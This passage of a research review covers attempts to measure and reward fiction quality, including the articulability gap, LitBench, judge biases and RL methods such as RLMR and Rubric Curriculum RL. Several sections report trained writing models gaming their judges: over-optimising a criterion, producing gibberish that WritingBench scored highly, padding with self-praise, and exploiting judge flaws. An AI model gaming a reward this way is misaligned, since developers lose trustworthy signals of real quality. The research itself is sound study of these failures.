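The weakest approach uses only programs. One of its best features for predicting story upvotes is meant to check the shape of the plot, but the code combines the length of the text, the number of paragraphs and whether words ending in -ed or -ing stay frequent after the opening third. An audit found that 918 of the 940 program features across all tasks were surface statistics like these. Only 17 tested whether something worked, and all 17 were for GitHub code. For fiction, then, the "verifiable" features do little more than count things. More sophisticated counting doesn't obviously help. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found a correlation of 0.07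 between people's ratings of creativity and the Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web.

The next predictor adds written criteria, such as whether a story reads smoothly aloud or keeps up small tensions from page to page. Spangher and colleagues generated some criteria with several automated methods, which used language models to compare popular and unpopular texts and propose what separated them. They took another 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guides and community rules. A model judge, Gemma 4 31B, then scored each story on one criterion at a time as 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable", and another model learned how much weight to give each score.

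The strongest predictor is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the texts and people's decisions about them, with the criterion scores also available. Its training includes no explanation of why one story did better than another.

The verifiability gap is the difference in performance between the criteria and the programs alone. The articulability gap is the difference between the trained model and the criteria. It represents the part of shared preference that a model can learn from examples but written criteria don't capture.

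### Measuring the gap with AUC

The measure of performance is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen popular text a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Suppose two popular stories score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The predictor ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly but places the popular story with 0.4 below the unpopular one with 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

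On r/WritingPrompts, the task was to separate stories with at least ten upvotes from those with fewer. The programs reached about 0.61, the criteria 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. Since guessing already earns 0.5, only the part above 0.5 counts as successful prediction, so the criteria capture

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

of the preference that the trained model can predict. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap. The denominator is what one fairly small model managed to learn from votes, so the criteria do not capture 57% of what makes a story good, or even 57% of what makes one popular.

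Creative writing and academic peer review have the largest gaps of the seven domains. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria capture at least 85% of the predictable preference on average, but they still miss some of it. Mathematicians voting on answers, for example, care about more than correctness.

### Spurious cues and missing criteria

This gap could be an illusion. The 0.792 would be too high if the trained model is exploiting cues unrelated to quality, and the researchers might have missed some good criteria, which would make 0.665 too low.

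The cues can be crude. In an early version of the r/WritingPrompts data, 1,957 of the "unpopular stories" were copies of a notice that moderators leave when they remove a post. For the Wigleaf list, the team first downloaded the winners from live web pages and the losers from an archive. That difference in source alone identified the winners with an AUC of 0.90.

Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for features that predict the label for the wrong reason. They tested whether each feature carried information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it was only correlated with something else that affected the label. For example, first-person narration might predict upvotes only because horror prompts attracted both. They also had a language model assess whether each feature could plausibly measure quality. They then deleted the misleading cue from the texts, compared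 only texts that shared it, or subtracted its effect from the predictors' scores. To check the method, they planted false cues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the method detected all of them. However, the story data doesn't record who wrote each story, so the effect of a well-known author's following could still be mistaken for quality.

To estimate the value of missing criteria, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a new search turns up mostly familiar species, few remain. Here, if the last round of proposals raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the value still to be found is at most about

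G × μ / (1 − μ).

For instance, if the last gain was 0.004 and 40% of proposals were new, the limit would be 0.004 × 0.4/0.6, or under 0.003. The formula assumes that searches find valuable criteria first. The team checked it by stopping earlier searches partway through and comparing the predicted limit with what later rounds found. The limit held in all 30 cases.

Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC for predicting story upvotes from 0.607 to 0.665. The estimated limit is 0.668, so writing more criteria of the same kind would add almost nothing. Removing spurious cues had a larger effect. It lowered the trained model's AUC by 0.05, and the AUC appeared to be heading towards 0.73. Spangher and colleagues put the gap between the criteria and the trained model at 34–43% of the predictable preference. Comparing the two limits, 0.668 and 0.73, gives only about 27%, although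 the same corrections might also lower the criteria's AUC. A gap remains either way, but 43% is best read as the top of a range.

The trained model predicted readers' preferences better than the criteria judge even though it was given less of each story, about 4,000 characters from the beginning against 6,000 that included the ending. The gap also appears between stories written for the same prompt, so the trained model cannot have learned only which prompts attract votes. Its advantage is real but not overwhelming. When the two predictors ranked different stories first for a prompt, the community's favourite was the trained model's choice 1.5 times as often as the criteria judge's.

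The study included no rubric written by a professional writer or editor, a large omission that limits its results to criteria that language models can find and apply. An experienced fiction editor might be able to put more of what readers prefer into words.

### Jokes, prize lists and crowds

Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on r/Jokes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest domains to put into words. The strongest single criteria were whether a joke was likely to be shared (AUC 0.613) and how well it misled the reader before the reveal (0.607). Across the humour tasks, programs captured only 34% of what the criteria captured, the lowest proportion of any domain, so a joke's mechanism appears to be hard to compute even though it is easy to describe.

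This is encouraging for training a model on jokes with a rubric, but the 85% has limits. The scored sample left out jokes shorter than 200 characters, and so most of the forum's jokes and nearly all one-liners. A high share can mean either that the criteria are good or that the trained model learned little beyond them. The most extreme case was a set of 72 *Saturday Night Live* sketches, half of which aired and half of which the producers cut after the dress rehearsal. The programs and criteria predicted which sketches aired no better than chance, presumably because the decision depended on performance and timing rather than the script.

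The articulability gap also varies with who does the judging. In creative writing, crowd votes show the large gap described above, but experts' best-of lists show none. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, the norms that a group shares and keeps changing without writing them down.

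The absence of a gap for experts' lists doesn't show that experts' taste is easy to write down, because Wigleaf's is the only such list with enough stories to train on. The task is to tell its 404 winners from 1,164 other stories on the same expert longlist, and a simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.541, close to guessing. If a trained model can learn little about a preference, it can't beat the criteria by much. Spangher and colleagues report that, across tasks, the relative size of the gap is unrelated to how predictable the preference is, but that doesn't make one small, nearly unpredictable task good evidence. Peer review shows the pattern more convincingly, though the differences are much smaller: criteria capture 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations.

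### What choosing by criteria loses

Two annotators read the texts that the trained model rated much higher than the criteria did and tried to say what those texts had in common. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. But a judge can look for "a surprising ending" and still not tell a good surprise from a bad one, and turning such descriptions into new criteria closed almost none of the gap.

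The team then compared choosing stories by the criteria with choosing them by the trained model. For each prompt, they collected 18 stories from three language models under six instructions, along with stories by people, and ranked the whole set with each predictor. The trained model's top-ranked story averaged the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking. The criteria's top-ranked story averaged only the 60th percentile in the trained model's ranking, where a random pick would average about the 50th. Choosing by the trained model therefore preserved most of what the criteria measure, but choosing by the criteria lost most of the taste they don't capture.

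Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave higher scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For one prompt about a necromancer, the story that scored highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The trained model gave a higher score to a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff.

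Some of this asymmetry follows from the design, because the trained model has access to the criterion scores but the criteria judge doesn't have access to what the trained model has learned. No human readers chose between the generated stories, and nobody trained a model on either ranking. The result gives reason to expect that rubric training will produce well-constructed stories with little voice, but training experiments are needed to test this.

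### Whether models can learn unwritten taste

Spangher and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion for tasks such as creative writing, suggesting that "AI may never surpass humans". Their own results fit this conclusion poorly, because the articulability gap consists, by definition, of preferences that a language model did learn. An 8-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, learned them from upvotes without anyone explaining them. The gap is evidence that rubrics teach taste poorly and that examples teach it better.

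Evidence of a permanent limit would require preferences that people share but no trained model can predict, and the study doesn't isolate any. The trained model's errors reflect a mixture of chance, individual taste and perhaps something deeper, which the authors say they don't separate.

They also offer a philosophical argument, which they call speculative. They suggest that part of the value of fiction, humour and music lies in the sense that writer and reader share an understanding, and that groups keep changing their norms so that no fixed rule can capture them. Collins's example of such a task is writing a genuine love letter. The argument may well hold for love letters, but if it held for stories by strangers on the internet, taste learned from old votes should quickly go out of date. The second large study shows that this did not happen on r/WritingPrompts.

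Still, a model that recognises voice and subtext may be unable to write with them, and a policy trained against a predictor with an AUC below 0.8 has plenty of errors to exploit. These are reasons to doubt any particular training method, but they don't establish that human writers will always be ahead.

### LitBench

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used the same forum to test whether a model judge without special training can replace one trained on readers' choices. Their benchmark consists of pairs of human-written stories, with 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 from 2023 onwards for testing.

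Raw upvotes are a poor guide to preference, so the pairs had to meet several conditions. Each story had at least ten upvotes, and the two stories' upvote counts differed by at least 25%. The more popular story also had to be the later one, so that longer visibility couldn't explain its lead. It was still the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team discarded pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular. The filtering helped. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, reached 70%, and it usually chose the longer story.

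| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Trained reward models (best of each type) | 78% |
| Trained reward model that reasons in writing first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained for the task | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained for the task | 70% |
| Small open models, untrained for the task | 58–66% |

The best trained models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, beat every off-the-shelf judge, but those judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how today's much stronger models would do. Untrained judges generally improved with size, which supports the optimists' view. Among trained models that gave a verdict without reasoning, size made no significant difference, and versions with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. That fits the *WorldPM* result for subjective preferences.

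Written reasoning usually helps models with mathematics, but here it lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues suggest that the explanations add noise. The articulability gap is a more specific possible explanation, since a judge that must first state its reasons may give too much weight to qualities that are easy to state. But the reasoning came from GPT-4.1, which agrees with readers only 70% of the time, so the trained judge may simply have learned to copy a weaker judge's arguments.

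The reward model did less well in a test with human readers than its headline result suggests. The team generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and had the reward model pick the best and worst of each set. When 46 crowd workers compared these picks, they preferred the model's best story 56.4% of the time, an Elo gap of only about 45 points between the top and bottom of 64 stories. On five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of edited and model-generated text, the same reward model scored near chance on four (47% to 54%) and 67% on the fifth.

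This result matters more for training than the 78% does. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the policy's own drafts, not stories from Reddit. Those drafts resemble one another far more than stories by different people do, and on that kind of text the reward model was barely more accurate than chance.

### Biases of model judges

Judges that haven't been trained on readers' choices may also overrate model-written stories. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the 115 human raters nor the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was told who wrote each story. On a creativity scale from 1 to 5, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the model stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every model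 story a 5.

Such uniform scores would be useless as a reward for GRPO. The judge's scores varied more on the human stories, but its rankings of those stories correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Its highest correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, which is close to a measure of detail. The correlations are low partly because the human ratings were noisy and each story had only about two. The experiment also used a single, older judge and asked for absolute scores, which tend to work less well than comparisons.

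Authorship labels reverse the preference for model prose. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes under false labels. Attributing a passage to AI shifted judgements against it by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 among 13 language models. A judge can therefore favour the style of model prose but rate it lower when told that a model wrote it.

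The judge in *Writing-Zero* was biased towards whichever text came first, but this bias seems to be fading in some newer judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost no effect of position in five models. Formatting was now the main problem. Four of the five preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, choosing it in 73–97% of a sample of pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators. However, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, found that order still swayed many of them, and that length swayed them more.

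The bias towards length is the most persistent because it partly matches what readers prefer. Readers on r/WritingPrompts tend to upvote longer stories, so a judge that favours them will score well on data not corrected for length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models also favour longer responses, so training on human choices doesn't remove the bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in only three of four judges, and warns that a single figure for agreement with people can hide such differences. Policies trained against two judges that both score 73% on LitBench could therefore turn out quite different.

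### How far readers agree

Readers' disagreements with one another limit how often any judge can agree with them. When Motwani and colleagues had three experts compare pairs of stories, any two of the experts agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8% of the pairs.

The best possible accuracy isn't simply equal to that figure. Suppose two readers agree 80% of the time. If every pair of stories divides readers 89 to 11, two random readers will agree about 80% of the time, and a judge that always names the majority's choice will match a random reader 89% of the time. If readers are instead unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 80% of the time, but no judge can do better than 80%. In general, for an agreement rate of a, the ceiling lies between a and

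(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For the experts' agreement rates, that means a ceiling somewhere between 77% and 92%. LitBench may have a different ceiling, so the 78% that trained judges score on it doesn't show that they have almost reached the limit. The ceiling could be higher because the judges are predicting the verdict of a whole crowd, which is steadier than one reader's choice. It could also be lower because upvotes depend partly on timing and the author's reputation, which no judge can infer from the text.

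Agreement also depends heavily on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured it with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On writing quality, 28 readers trained in creative-writing master's programmes reached 0.41, while 516 college-educated general readers reached 0.08. If readers choose each option about equally often, those values correspond to agreement on roughly 70% and 54% of pairs. The ceiling on accuracy in predicting one trained reader's choices is then between 70% and 82%, and for one general reader between 54% and 64%.

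LitBench's 56.4% falls inside that last range. If its crowd workers agreed as little as these general readers did, the score may be low because the reward model was bad at judging model-written stories, or because readers had almost no shared taste for it to predict. More readings per story would help to distinguish these explanations, but only if readers want broadly the same thing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) treats each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of the text's features, with weights that differ from person to person. Trained readers' judgments are much more consistent, but a model that learns from them learns their taste, which often differs from the general public's.

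## Training experiments with judged rewards in fiction

The *LitBench* results suggest that trained judges are much less reliable on stories by models than on those by people. To find out whether such a judge can still improve a model's writing, researchers have to train a model against it and ask readers about the results. Several teams tried this in 2025 and 2026, with rewards ranging from a mark out of ten to a series of contests between drafts.

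### Absolute scores against a rubric

The simplest reward gives each draft its own mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern, in medicine and science rather than fiction. For each training question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained, which had 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini marked them, and GRPO reinforced those that scored above average. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10 worked better than adding up yes-or-no decisions on each criterion, as in the formula for the bear story.

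On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, a model trained on marks given without a rubric scored 23.9%, and one trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. Part of that gain came from the reference answers. When the strong model wrote the rubrics without seeing them, the trained model's score fell to 32.0%, only slightly above the 31.7% it reached with a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric. Most doctors would accept a good reference answer to a medical question, but a story prompt has no such answer, and criteria drawn from one good story could penalise another.

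*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter model on writing tasks without reference answers. For each request, Qwen3-32B proposed 15 to 20 qualities it judged relevant, merged them into five to eight, and described the levels of success for each. The model being trained saw the rubric before it began writing. Its score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 on WritingBench, which contains a thousand or more requests ranging from business reports to fiction. That put it above Qwen3-32B (0.788), which had written the training rubrics and marked the drafts, and slightly above Kimi K2 (0.859), which has a trillion parameters. Given its size, the model more likely learned to meet explicit criteria, which is what WritingBench marks, than to write better than Kimi K2.

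### Four stories with the same mark

Absolute scores provide no training signal when the judge gives every draft the same score. Suppose four stories about the bear and the seal, A to D, each score 8 out of 10. The mean is 8, so every advantage is 8 − 8 = 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt even if A is much better than D. Dividing by the standard deviation can't help, because there is no difference to enlarge. Zhao's team discards such groups.

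Now let the judge compare the stories two at a time, which takes six comparisons. Say that A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Each story's reward is the share of its three contests that it won:

| Story | Mark out of 10 | Advantage from marks | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
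| D | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The average win rate is always one half, because every contest has exactly one winner. Unlike rubric marks, it can't rise towards a maximum, so the model always has something to learn from. For the same reason, a developer can't use the win rates to tell whether this week's drafts are better than last week's.

If the four stories are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, the contests still produce advantages with a typical size of 0.29, compared with 0.37 for the perfectly consistent ranking in the table. Absolute marks would have left the model unchanged, but pairwise rewards push it in a random direction. This is noise rather than bias, so it tends to cancel out over many prompts.

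### Pairwise reward models

Jia and colleagues built *Writing-Zero* around a judge that compares two texts. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, writes principles that suit the request, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. The team trained it on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known human preferences, mostly in Chinese. To train the writing model, they sampled a group of texts for each request and picked one at random as a temporary reference. Every text that beat the reference received a reward of +1, and every other text received −1. Since the reference comes from the current group, it improves as the writing model does.

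*Writing-Zero* also trained the same base model with an ordinary reward model, which scores one text at a time. On a test of cultural and creative writing, the ordinary reward model matched human preferences on 64.7% of pairs, against 57.5% for the pairwise one. But the model trained on its scores wrote worse. Early in that run, some responses turned into gibberish, and by the end the model's explanations of its own merits were about seven times as long as those of the model trained with the pairwise reward model. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will hold up in training.

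WritingBench failed to detect the gibberish and gave the model that produced it 8.87, the highest score in the comparison, ahead of DeepSeek R1 (8.55) and *Writing-Zero* (8.29). Any improvement that shows up mainly on WritingBench, including *Writer-R1*'s, therefore needs checking by other means.

Jia and colleagues ran a small human evaluation of a sister model, Writing-R1, which started from a model already trained on example answers. Evaluators rated Writing-R1 better than its starting point on 47 of 166 requests, worse on 13 and about equal on 106, which is a clear gain. Against a version trained with the ordinary reward model, it was rated better on 28, worse on 18 and equal on 120. If those two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the human evidence for the pairwise method itself is weak.

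In *Rewarding Creativity*, another Alibaba team (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge specifically for stories. Professional screenwriters picked one story continuation from each of more than 4,000 pairs but gave no reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each pair twice, once in each order, and explained its verdicts. Both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice for about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, and the team taught their judge to imitate the reasoning for those. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, rewarding the judge for reaching the right verdict.

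The finished judge agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time on a test of 500 pairs. In *LitBench*, reasoning made a trained judge less accurate, possibly because it had copied the arguments of a weaker one. Li and colleagues reduced that risk by discarding arguments that led to the wrong choice. But they also added pairs labelled only by language models, keeping those on which all the models agreed. That filter removes random errors but keeps any preference that the models share and screenwriters don't. The team then used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, and reported that its stories were better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The earlier training on stories may explain some of that advantage.

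### Reference answers that get harder

Drafts can also compete against answers written in advance. *Tournament Style RL* uses a fixed set of these answers, which works until the model can beat them all. Every draft then earns full marks, so the scores can't show which draft is better, as with the four 8s. The same problem occurs when every draft loses.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Writing-RL*, dealt with this by using progressively better references. For each request, they collected answers from the untrained policy and four stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and had a judge rank them by quality. The policy's new draft is first compared with its own untrained answer. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and after a win the next better answer becomes the reference. The judge tends to favour whichever text it reads first, so the team always put the new draft second,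 which halved the number of comparisons and made winning harder.

The results separate what a model learns by competing from what it learns by copying. On a creative-writing benchmark scored by a model judge, fine-tuning on example answers had already raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 49.3 to 70.2. Doubling the number of examples gave 69.6, and imitating the reference answers gave 68.9, so copying had stopped helping. Competing against the same references raised the score to 73.2 with one algorithm and 75.4 with GRPO, compared with 80.5 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning therefore produced a further gain, but a much smaller one than the earlier imitation had. The method is also limited because the references go no higher than the stronger models' best answer.

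Judging drafts against each other avoids setting a maximum score, but it takes many more comparisons, since eight drafts make 28 pairs. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains models for open-ended tasks generally, describes a way to use only seven, by comparing one anchor draft with each of the others. Two drafts that both beat the anchor are then hard to tell apart. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead shuffles the drafts into small groups, has a judge pick winners to advance, and repeats the whole tournament several times to average out lucky draws.

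### Combining quality with rules

Many writing requests include requirements that are easy to check. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and use no more than 15 words. A reward model gives 9.0 to a slogan that breaks these rules and 8.9 to one that follows them, so training on quality alone reinforces the slogan that breaks the rules.

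When the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on quality alone, it received the highest quality rewards of any version, but its answers grew to over 1,400 tokens on average and its accuracy on a test of checkable instructions fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. Training only on the rules lowered the model's WritingBench score from 6.14 to 5.73. Earlier work had combined several rewards with fixed weights. *LongWriter-Zero*, for instance, averaged the advantages from separate reward models for length, quality and format. But with fixed weights, a draft that breaks the rules can still score above average if it is written well enough.

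*RLMR* subtracts a penalty just large enough to prevent that. With n drafts, of which k break a rule, the penalty is

(n × (highest score among the rule-breakers + margin) − sum of all scores) / (n − k).

In the paper's example, three drafts have a total score of 19, and one that scored 8 breaks a rule. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19)/2 = 4. This lowers that draft's score to 4 and the mean to 5, so the draft is 1 below the mean, as the margin requires. The penalty therefore depends on the other drafts' scores, and no one has to decide in general how many points of style a broken rule is worth.

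The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by human experts. The section on human evaluation, which covered 200 requests, gives lower figures. *RLMR* won 45.5% of comparisons with the model trained on quality alone and 33.5% of those with the fixed-weight version, and tied or lost the rest. Counting each of the remaining comparisons with the quality-only model as half a win raises 45.5% to 72.75%, but that would be correct only if they were all ties. Liao and colleagues may have calculated the figure another way. It is safer to conclude that experts preferred *RLMR* to quality-only training, by a margin that 72.75% may overstate.

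Part of that margin comes from following instructions more closely rather than writing better. The requests cover 30 genres of Chinese writing. In one case study, a doctor needs a reply to a patient's letter, and the reply must open and close with specified sentences. The quality-only model wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. In a harder comparison, against the best of six answers from models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained 32-billion-parameter model won only 11.6% of the time, up from 3.9% before training.

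### Models that judge themselves

All these methods use a separate judge, which has to be trained or borrowed from a stronger model. Moonshot AI avoided this for Kimi K2, according to the model's 2025 technical report. One copy of Kimi K2 writes several responses, and another copy, the critic, compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics describe general values, some come from human annotators for particular kinds of request, and some forbid known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. Meanwhile, Moonshot AI keeps training the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that better judgement there will carry over to tasks without them.

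That hope resembles Amodei's argument about transfer, applied to the judge instead of the writer. Moonshot's report doesn't compare fiction from versions of the model with and without self-critique, so Kimi K2's reputation as a writer can't show whether the hope is justified. An experiment by Motwani and colleagues at Oxford and Microsoft Research isolates the effect of self-judgement much better.

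### Rubric Curriculum RL

Before any training, they tested whether a model could recognise the better of its own stories. Qwen3-4B wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single ordinary draft more than half the time when N was two, and more often as N grew. The larger Qwen3-8B gained more at every N. If GPT-5.2's preferences are sound, the generation-verification gap exists in fiction.

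Then they tried to turn the gap into training. The judge is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, so there is no stronger teacher and no human preference data. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion is

(number of other stories it beats) / 7.

Training begins with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks. A new one arrives every 100 steps: plot, then character, then tension, and so on up to originality, the thirteenth, at step 1,200. After the first stage, the total reward is

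½ × (win rate on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average win rate on all the earlier ones).

At step 350, for example, tension is the newest criterion and has half the weight, while prompt, plot and character have a sixth each. A story that beats six of the other seven stories on tension and an average of three across the other criteria earns ½ × 0.86 + ½ × 0.43, or 0.64.

Judging one criterion at a time gives the model clearer feedback. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally in a single verdict, a difference in originality affects that verdict only a thirteenth as much as it would affect a verdict on originality alone. The information in a comparison depends on the square of this effect, so for two closely matched stories, Motwani and colleagues calculate that an overall verdict carries about 1/169 as much information about originality as a separate one. Adding the separate win rates into one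 reward loses some of this advantage, but the newest criterion always keeps half the weight.

The interval of 100 steps comes from a small experiment on over-optimisation. The team trained each model for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Introducing a new criterion at that point changes the target before the model has learned to exploit the old one.

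For comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B on absolute scores from a fixed rubric. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but the rate at which GPT-5.2 preferred its stories to the untrained model's levelled off at 55–65% within a few hundred steps. Its phrasing became more repetitive, and one story has a string of stray symbols in the middle of its first sentence. With the curriculum and pairwise rewards, the preference rate rose to about 75% by step 1,300, averaged over five runs, and repetition fell below the starting level.

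### The human results and the effect of size

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time for overall quality, 66.1% for originality and 61.5% for coherence. The sampling error on that many pairs is about two percentage points, and the annotators showed no significant preference for longer stories. This is the best evidence so far that a model's own judgments, though imperfect, can be used to make its fiction better for human readers.

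The team repeated the training with models of other sizes, each judged by a frozen copy of itself. The win rate over the untrained version rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 73.9% at 4 billion, but only to 75.2% at 14 billion, even though the largest model had the advantage of 12 drafts per prompt instead of eight. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did better than all of these, at 76.4%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the method becomes more effective as models grow, including at the scale of the leading models. The results support only part of that conclusion, because very small models clearly make poor judges of their own work, but the trend is nearly flat beyond about 4 billion parameters.

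### Weak points in the evidence

The model judges disagree about how much the stories improved. On Creative Writing Bench, three of them rated the trained model against the untrained one:

| Judge | Elo gain | Win rate implied by that gain | Win rate in direct comparison | Rubric score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 577 | 97% | 69.3% | 45.4 → 50.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 524 | 95% | 65.4% | 51.2 → 58.1 |
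| Claude 4.5 Opus | 105 | 65% | 59.2% | 40.8 → 40.0 |

The Elo gains and the direct win rates differ partly because the benchmark's ratings also reflect the size of each win and contests with other models, whereas the direct comparison only counts which of two stories won. Even so, the Elo gain alone suggests a much larger improvement than the solid one in the direct comparison. One training variant gained 638 Elo points but won only 51.4% of its direct comparisons, practically a draw. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories more often than not, but gave them slightly lower marks when scoring them one at a time.

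It is also unclear how much the curriculum contributes. The team removed parts of the method and measured the win rate over the untrained model again, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute marks, fixed rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Absolute marks, curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Pairwise, fixed rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Pairwise, curriculum (full method) | 73.9% | 69.3% |
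| Full method, three random orders of criteria | 73.9–81.0% | 51.4–72.1% |
| Full method with a KL penalty | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing stories in pairs. The curriculum adds 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other, and makes almost no difference with absolute marks. A FictionBench run covers only 40 pairs of stories. GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times, which reduces the noise in its verdicts but doesn't add stories, so a single run is likely to have an error of about seven points, which is larger than the curriculum's effect. Its planned order, from basic craft to style, did no better on FictionBench than three random orders.

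The KL penalty removed nearly all the gain, perhaps because it had much the same effect as stopping training early, as it did for Gao and colleagues. The model apparently has to move far from its starting point to write better stories, but moving that far also makes it more likely to exploit the judge's flaws.

On health advice, by contrast, the curriculum with absolute marks did almost as well as the full method, improving HealthBench scores by 13.4% against 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues point out that a judge can check fairly objectively whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so the judge's absolute marks are informative. Whether a plot is clear is more a matter of opinion, so comparisons help more in fiction.

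The human annotators compared the full method only with the untrained model, not with the fixed-rubric or no-curriculum versions or with different points in training. The claim that quality keeps rising past 1,000 steps therefore rests on GPT-5.2's judgments. The experiment also doesn't show what happens after step 1,300, when the list of criteria has run out and the target is fixed again. Writing more criteria might postpone that point, but Spangher and colleagues estimated that further criteria of the same kind would add almost nothing to a judge's ability to predict readers' votes.

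The trained model still loses to larger models that had none of this training. Before training, Qwen3-4B won 12.1% of its contests with Qwen3-8B and 1.8% with the 14-billion-parameter version. Afterwards it won 40.0% and 27.9%. That is a large gain for a method that needs only 200 prompts and a few days on modest hardware, but doubling the number of parameters improved the stories more, as judged by GPT-5.2, than 1,300 steps of reinforcement learning did.

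### POLARIS

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) went back to absolute marks but used a much stronger judge and added human-written stories to the training. Gemini 3 Flash scored each draft on six merits, including character and voice, and ten faults, including predictability and over-explanation. The team added a fault for overwrought language after models trained for the merits began to write purple prose. They also had to scale down the rewards of very short stories, which scored well because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults.

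For each prompt, the policy, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote five drafts, and a published human story completed the group of six to keep the drafts from converging on the same score. The mean and standard deviation come from the five drafts alone. The human story's advantage is its distance above that mean, in standard deviations, multiplied by a weight that rises to 0.4. If the drafts average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the human story scores 0.6, its advantage at full weight is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the model becomes more likely to write like it. The 1,388 stories came from 100 anthologies, and a training run took 160 steps and cost just under $500.

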